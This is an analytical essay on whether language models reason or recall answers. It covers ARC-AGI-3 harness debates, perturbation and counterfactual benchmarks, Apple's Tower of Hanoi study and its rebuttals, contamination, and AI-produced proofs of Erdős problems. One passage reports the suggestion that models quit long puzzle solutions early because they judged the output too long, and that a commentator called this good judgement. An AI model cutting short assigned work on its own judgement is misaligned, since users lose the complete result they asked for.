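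The foundation credits Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles is another plausible factor, and cites results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of game instead of discovering its rules. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

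Ning says this pattern fits training on similar puzzle games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. We would expect the same pattern from a person who has played many puzzle games, and such a person can still reason. Testing each new model on games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 in both format and content, as Witness begins to do, would show how much of the skill is general.

### Is the reasoner the model or the whole system?

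When a model wins a game using a memory, an interpreter and a summary of its past moves, it isn't obvious how much the model and each of these aids contributed. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify how a harness should handle memory, tools, planning or the number of calls to the model.

OpenAI argues for judging the system that people actually use. Its models learn to keep their private reasoning over a long conversation, and its products keep it too, so a harness that deletes the reasoning after each move tests the model in a condition it wasn't trained for. The comparison with human players also supports this, since they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody would measure a person's reasoning by erasing that memory between moves. Similarly, a mathematician who uses pencil and paper still gets credit for the proof,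 because the paper only stores the steps.

The foundation argues that models should be tested alone because a harness can contain other people's reasoning. As an extreme example, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Researchers at Duke University designed a less extreme one around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The researchers had apparently supplied a strategy that suited the first game, and the model couldn't produce one for the second.

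Both arguments are sound, because they are about different kinds of harness. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, makes a similar distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost. Memory provided by such a setting helps the model keep its own ideas without giving it new ones, so it meets the condition that nobody else should supply the key idea. An interpreter is a harder case because, although it also contributes no strategy, it can replace a long derivation with a search, and the human players had nothing like it. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

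The available scores can roughly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning retained and its record condensed, reached 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra, with similar settings and maximum effort, reached 98.6% on the harder private ones. Both had the same kind of memory, so the difference must come mostly from the model. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 98.6% came from the harness, since its weights didn't change. But the memory behind this rise held only observations from the game and Astra's earlier reasoning about them.

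## Which tests can tell reasoning from recall?

A correct answer is evidence of reasoning only if recall would probably have given a wrong one, and a wrong answer is evidence of recall only if a system that reasons would probably have got it right. Several of the best-known results about language models fail one of these conditions.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this can happen. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but slips once in every 10,000 moves. The probability that it writes out the whole solution correctly is

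$$0.9999^{32{,}767} \approx 0.038$$

This model fails 96% of the time, and a model that doesn't know the method fails every time. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, seeing a failure raises the probability that the model doesn't know the method from 50% to only 51%.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Recall here means what Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, or reconstructing something close to the training text. General reasoning means applying a procedure that works whatever the content. A third, intermediate possibility is that a model may have learned procedures that work only for cases like those in its training. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when researchers change a familiar problem.

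| Change | Recall | Partial generalisation | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same structure | Lower accuracy if the original wording was in training | Little or no change | No change |
| New rule, stated in the prompt | Answers that fit the old rule | Lower accuracy, especially for rare rules | Same accuracy, allowing for extra steps |
| More steps | Failure beyond the lengths found in training text | Faster decline than errors on single steps predict | The decline that errors on single steps predict |
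| Rare wording or a rare answer | Large drop, with errors that resemble common text | Moderate drop | No change |

Testing a model on a problem with a new rule distinguishes all three hypotheses. Changing only the names in a problem does little to distinguish partial generalisation from general reasoning. A longer problem distinguishes the three hypotheses only if researchers also measure how often the model gets a single step wrong.

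### School problems with small changes

The best-known test of the first kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most of the roughly 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

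Some of the variation in scores between versions is due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so scores of 75% and 85% on two sets would not be surprising. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. A consistent drop from the published version is better evidence of recall than variation in scores among the new versions.

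Mirzadeh and colleagues also added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. These remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

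Such errors look like recall of a pattern in which every number in a problem gets used. But a pupil who has learned that school problems rarely contain irrelevant details might make the same mistake, and the study did not test people. Later reasoning models do much better on simple problems of this kind, though their accuracy can still vary between versions that differ only in irrelevant details.

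### Familiar tasks under new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the task but changed a convention that people usually assume. One of their 11 tasks was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and carrying begins at nine. A model that recalls ordinary base-10 sums will answer 34 + 57 with 91. The correct answer in base 9 is 102. The 4 and 7 make eleven, which is one nine and 2, so the sum ends in 2 and carries 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make nine, which is written as 10.

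They also asked simple questions to check that the models understood the new convention. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, usually did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the normal ones. These results fit partial generalisation best, because recall of ordinary sums can't explain the successes and a procedure that worked equally well in any base wouldn't have produced the drop.

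They are also several model generations old. GPT-5 answered most of the altered mathematics questions in *MatheMagic* correctly once it had examples of the new rules. Recall of ordinary mathematics does not easily explain this, because it would have given the wrong answer to most of the questions.

### Common and rare answers

A test can also keep the procedure the same and vary only how common the answer is, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argued that training on next-token prediction should affect a model's performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Decoding a sentence takes the same steps however likely the sentence is.

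GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not reliably decoding letter by letter. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1 on shift ciphers and found that its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Reasoning training had therefore raised accuracy on both likely and unlikely answers, but a gap between them remained.

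A preference for likely answers is compatible with some reasoning. A person reading a smudged note uses the likely wording to fill in what they can't read, and this usually makes them more accurate. But the cipher text was legible, and a model that decodes each letter correctly has no reason to replace an odd sentence with an ordinary one. The gap therefore suggests that the model's decoding was unreliable and that it used probability to compensate for its errors.

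### Tracing an answer to its sources

All these tests infer the role of training text from the model's answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for the relevant documents directly. It used influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a training document had counted slightly more in training. The study applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and five million documents from the models' pretraining data.

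For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, such as the slope of a line through two points, they usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results, but many explained or demonstrated a procedure in a formula or computer code. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, while each factual question depended on its own set of documents.

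The models had evidently learned a method from worked examples and applied it to numbers that the influential documents did not contain. This is evidence against recall of answers. It doesn't show how general the method was, since finding a slope from two points is a common exercise and the training text contained many worked cases. The researchers also searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed an influential document that contained an answer.

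### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

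| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which most models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n - 1$ | About 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers across one gap, moving only forward | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents, leaving no actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to $n$ | About 3 pairs |
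| Blocks World | Interleave two stacks of blocks into one | Roughly proportional to $n$ | Depends on the model; near zero by 30 blocks |

On the easiest versions, the models without a thinking mode did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty. On the hardest versions, both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

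Giving the models an algorithm didn't help. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive solution, which moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the rest back on top. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result on Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied there was a search that tries every legal move and backs up when stuck. Following it takes about as much work as solving the puzzle from scratch, so this second result is only weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

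Gary Marcus had long argued that language models fail outside the range of their training data. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, says the collapse confirms that even the newest reasoning models have this weakness.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was written largely by Claude Opus. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and considered it full of errors. Some of the paper's points still deserve an answer.

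One concerns length. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes some 328,000 tokens, five times the models' limit of 64,000. The models couldn't have written it out in full however well they knew the puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all results above 12 disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse at 8 disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens and the models tended to make their first mistake at around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

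Lawsen suggests that the models stopped because they judged the full list too long, and cites an output in which a model gave this reason. In The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, calls such behaviour good judgement. Stopping early could explain short answers, but not illegal moves in the first fifth of a solution.

Lawsen correctly objected that Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. They now report only the smaller versions and point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a version that takes 11 crossings to solve.

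In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. The model easily solved the versions with two or three pairs and a boat for two, including the one that the models tested by Apple had failed to solve. It also solved 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

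These results make sense if the model looks for a pattern. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeating until everyone is across. Every actor always travels with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rules, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With a boat that holds three, the pairs have to split up, and few sequences are safe. The model failed where the plan was hard to find and succeeded on a solution many times longer, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes.

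Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the method. But the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so it is among the easiest things for a model to recall. Asking for it avoids the problem of slips, but can't show whether a model reasoned or recalled the answer.

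### Slips or ignorance?

If random slips caused the failures, shorter outputs might not help, because the slips would still add up over a whole game. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled from about 8 disks. When two copies of it took turns, they began to fail at 4 disks, mostly by making legal moves back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a model make one move at a time and showed it the new position after each move. This didn't delay the collapse either.

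A direct test is to supply the method and see how errors grow. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first $c$ moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. They also supplied a rule that picks the disk for each move from the move's number in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew.

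They explain this by small errors in the model's attention to earlier tokens. When a long text contains many similar tokens, the model gives a little weight to the wrong ones, and a wrong token comes out once the combined error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

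$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A constant slip rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50, 40% at 200 and 16% at 400. So the formula predicts a long stretch of near-perfect results followed by a steep fall, which is roughly the shape of Apple's curves. A constant slip rate fitted their data poorly.

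The formula described nearly all the results on eight tasks, from reversing lists to multiplication, in about 200,000 prompts. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that noise explains the errors better than a collapse of reasoning does. But a good fit with two free numbers per curve doesn't prove that noise is the cause. The formula failed completely in one case, plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the errors followed no smooth curve until the prompt forced the model to use one particular method. The researchers suspect that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which is the kind of inconsistency sceptics have in mind.

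Apple's data contain another sign that noise isn't the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top 10 to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the solution for 10. If the model was following the standard method, it failed on moves that it could make in the smaller puzzle. Chance may account for some of these cases, but two large disks that haven't moved yet shouldn't affect a reliable method. Su and colleagues found that as the puzzle grew, the choices of the model they tested moved further from both the best moves and random ones. Its errors were becoming more systematic, whereas noise alone would have made its moves more random.

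*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) identifies one way early slips could lead to worse ones. Its experiments gave the models both the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when the text already contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting the models think before answering reduced it.

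These studies are evidence against the claim that the models failed because they didn't know what to do. They support a narrower criticism, that the models of 2025 could not reliably apply a known procedure for a few hundred steps. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose group published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

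### Have newer models overcome the collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. He gave no new results on the puzzles but said it would be interesting to revisit them. Kambhampati thinks Apple found the limit of how many steps a model has learned to follow in training. He thinks newer models can follow more steps, but probably haven't learned the underlying algorithms.

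Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a rerun, though their models came just before the ones Bubeck means. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, they tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They report that accuracy was high on small versions and fell abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing well on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

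They predicted that a model that reasons would get worse gradually, and that one that matches patterns would collapse suddenly. Stating the prediction in advance was good practice, but it is wrong because a model that reasons can also collapse suddenly. They note that if each move is right with probability $p$, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks is about $p^{2^n-1}$. With one slip per 1,000 moves, a model that knows the method would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point.

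*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) is probably closer to a test of Bubeck's claim, although it uses a different task. "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data. The paper reports results for two frontier models, called Sol and Opus. If Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, it is newer than GPT-5.5. Without tools, each model got 3 out of 100 problems right at a depth of 127. At 255, one got a single problem right and the other got none, which is about what a trivial strategy would score. When the models could write and run code, accuracy on deep problems was 88%, even with doubtful cases counted as failures.

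So the weakness had not disappeared from every frontier model, at least on that task, but we can't infer from this how such models would do on Apple's puzzles. The gain from code fits the view that the models knew what to do but could not carry it out without running code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test, as letting a student use software would in an exam on integration. That is a fair reason to exclude tools when testing whether a model can execute steps, but a weaker one when testing whether it understands the problem, because working out what to execute is part of understanding it.

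### Contamination

Contamination means that test problems or their solutions were in the training data. It can make recall look like reasoning on any published test. Researchers have several ways to check for it.

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, though a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases. Without access, they can ask the model to complete a question from its first half. Oren and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical check for models whose probabilities are available. Most benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has not seen the file has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random reshufflings.

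Comparing old and new tests is simpler, but only if they are equally hard. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests that the newer competition was easier. The models they examined did worse on it. This suggests that the training data included problems from 2024. Without the human scores, the models' drop could have meant that the 2025 problems were harder.

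A benchmark can be contaminated and have other faults too, as OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows. The benchmark has 500 real repair jobs from public software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

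That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A correct solution to one of these problems may fail because the test expects a detail missing from the description. A model that remembers the project's own fix can supply that detail and pass. Passing is therefore better evidence of recall than of skill, and failing is only weak evidence against skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability.

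New problems don't entirely separate reasoning from recall, because a model can become familiar with a test's format without seeing the hidden questions, as probably happened with the ARC grid puzzles.

### The same tests for people

Højer measures how stable a model's answers are when the wording changes, and connects this measure to the principle of invariance, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed as a requirement of rational choice. Their experiments show that people can violate it badly.

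In a 1981 study, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the first programme when told that 400 people would die under it. By Højer's measure, the distance between the two groups' answers is 0.5, where 0 is perfect stability and 1 is the maximum. Most critics of language models would not conclude from this that people can't reason.

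People also reason worse about unfamiliar content. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Checking it requires turning over the A and the 7, but few people choose both. Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students a problem with the same logic, in which they had to check that everyone drinking beer was over 19. About three quarters knew to check the beer drinker and the underage person, while hardly any solved the version with letters and numbers.

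A drop in performance on unfamiliar content therefore can't by itself show that a system only recalls, because the system may be reasoning with the help of familiar patterns, as people do. Chan similarly notes in The Decoder that people catch a ball by using learned shortcuts rather than solving equations. Still, the comparison with people doesn't excuse every failure. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi can keep going with a pencil and patience, and might notice and correct a wrong move. But Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how many would write out 255 moves without an error.

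### A test that could tell them apart

The faults in these studies suggest how to design a better one. Researchers would write new problems in pairs, with one problem following a familiar rule and the other an unfamiliar one. Both would have the same number of steps, the same number of choices at each step and answers of the same length. The researchers would keep the problems private until after the test and use a program to check that each one has a solution.

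They would then measure how often the model gets a single step wrong by giving it the rule and positions from the middle of a solution. If it gets 99.9% of single moves right and slips are its only errors, it should solve 77% of problems that take 255 moves. If it actually solves 75%, it is carrying out the procedure about as well as its slip rate allows. If it solves 5%, something else is going wrong, and the researchers should find out whether the model is losing track of the position or falling back on a more familiar pattern.

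People would take the same test, with the same instructions and the same chance to make notes. Suppose their accuracy drops from 85% on the familiar rule to 70% on the unfamiliar one, while the model's drops from 95% to 60%. People lose 15 points and the model loses 35, so only the extra 20 points need to be explained by the model's dependence on its training text. Without the human scores, a critic would probably attribute all 35 points to recall.

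The number of problems also matters. With 25 problems of each kind, as in Apple's samples, a difference between 90% and 80% is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The same difference is nearly three standard errors with 200 problems of each kind.

Both sides would have to write down what they expect before the test. Those who think the model is recalling answers would say how far accuracy should fall on the unfamiliar rule and which wrong answers should be common, such as 91 for 34 + 57 in base 9. Those who think it is reasoning would say how large a drop, beyond the drop seen in humans, would change their minds. If neither side can name a result that its view rules out, the test can't decide between them.

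## Do models solve problems whose answers no one had written down?

Open problems are a stronger test than the International Mathematical Olympiad because a model can't copy a solution from its training text if nobody has solved the problem. Several models solved five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025, but olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out.

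However, a problem that appears open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Erdős problems are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on his website. Bloom marked a problem as "open" if he knew of no solution, and he replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

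A model may solve a previously unsolved problem by applying a known technique that nobody had tried on it. A company may also run a model on thousands of problems and announce only the successes, or a mathematician may put the decisive idea in the prompt. To judge a result, we need to know how many problems the company tried, who checked the answer and what people contributed.

### The unit distance problem

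If you place $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart has $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid has about $2n$. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit raises the number to about $6n$, because most points then have 12 neighbours one unit away, including diagonal ones, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$. In 1946, Erdős used this idea to get $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that it must do so in any arrangement.

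In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an unreleased model had disproved his conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew these tools but hadn't expected them to matter for points on a plane.

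OpenAI says the model is a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a program that searches through proof strategies. The company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems but doesn't say how many. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. When Quanta Magazine asked whether a proof checker had helped, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that humans don't use one when they reason. If this account is complete, the model found the proof in text alone. Outsiders can't confirm that from the chain of thought, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of it.

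An overlooked earlier proof is unlikely here. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist who heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, because number theory turned out to be more relevant to such questions than they had suspected. OpenAI chose which mathematicians saw the result early, but Bloom has publicly criticised weak claims about Erdős problems.

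### Evolutionary search and proof checkers

Other systems combine a language model with software that tests its proposals. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used one called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The model writes programs that construct candidate solutions, another program scores the candidates, and the system prompts the model to vary the best ones, a process called evolutionary search. People choose the problems and decide how to score the answers.

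Quanta Magazine reports that this work rediscovered or improved the solutions to the 67 problems. The rediscovered solutions are weak evidence of novelty because they may have been in the training text. The improved solutions are new, but they may have come as much from trying and scoring thousands of variations as from any insight in the model.

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which a program can't score this way. For these, researchers use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. This lets a system discard wrong proofs without a human referee. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean.

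In an earlier large trial of this approach, described by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems in a public Lean collection. The agent resolved nine statements, which covered seven problems because some were parts or variants of the same one. It unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, according to the podcast episode *An AI Just Solved a 1996 Erdős Problem* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom consider the mathematical significance of those conjectures uncertain.

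Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the real problem and that the accompanying paper contains the same argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Lean therefore hadn't checked the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one.

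The originality of the solution in that case is also disputed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic who was working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Searching the published literature can't settle the dispute because his work was unpublished.

### Two out of 68

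Tao has complained that companies announce successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős partly in response. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his site, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access or human guidance, but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

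GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within these limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. The table covers all its attempts at the five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
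| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Two examples are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős asked whether the largest of $n$ such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The largest number is 8/16 of $2^n$ in the first set and 7/16 in the second, and the best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like. Its proof uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices and then turns them into sets of numbers.

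Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. Rare luck over many attempts is therefore a poor explanation for its success on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time. Luck is a better explanation for problems 548 and 571, each of which it solved once in three attempts.

The repeated solutions are also evidence against recall. Adamczewski and Bloom, after what they call a superficial first look, count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. A model reproducing one remembered proof would probably have given much the same argument each time.

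The score may understate what the models can do, because they also had to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the 18-page version could cite. A model could find such a proof and still use up its budget before finishing the code.

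By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The training data of every model Epoch had tested by then ended before the first of these solutions appeared.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already published ten results in August, on problems where it said the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Mathematicians who read the proofs found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reports. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but it didn't disclose how many.

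The next release was far larger and included the number of problems tried. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed.

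OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't check whether a prompt contained a useful hint.

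Lean had fully checked 42% of the results at release, but four days later Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and repaired 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only errors found in the first few days, and careful review of a long proof can take months.

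Number theorists have more closely examined one of the most important results, which concerns the zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, holds that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, but mathematicians had not ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model produced a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the hypothesis known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This bound implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ is wrong by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, compared with roughly $x^{1/2}$ under the full hypothesis.

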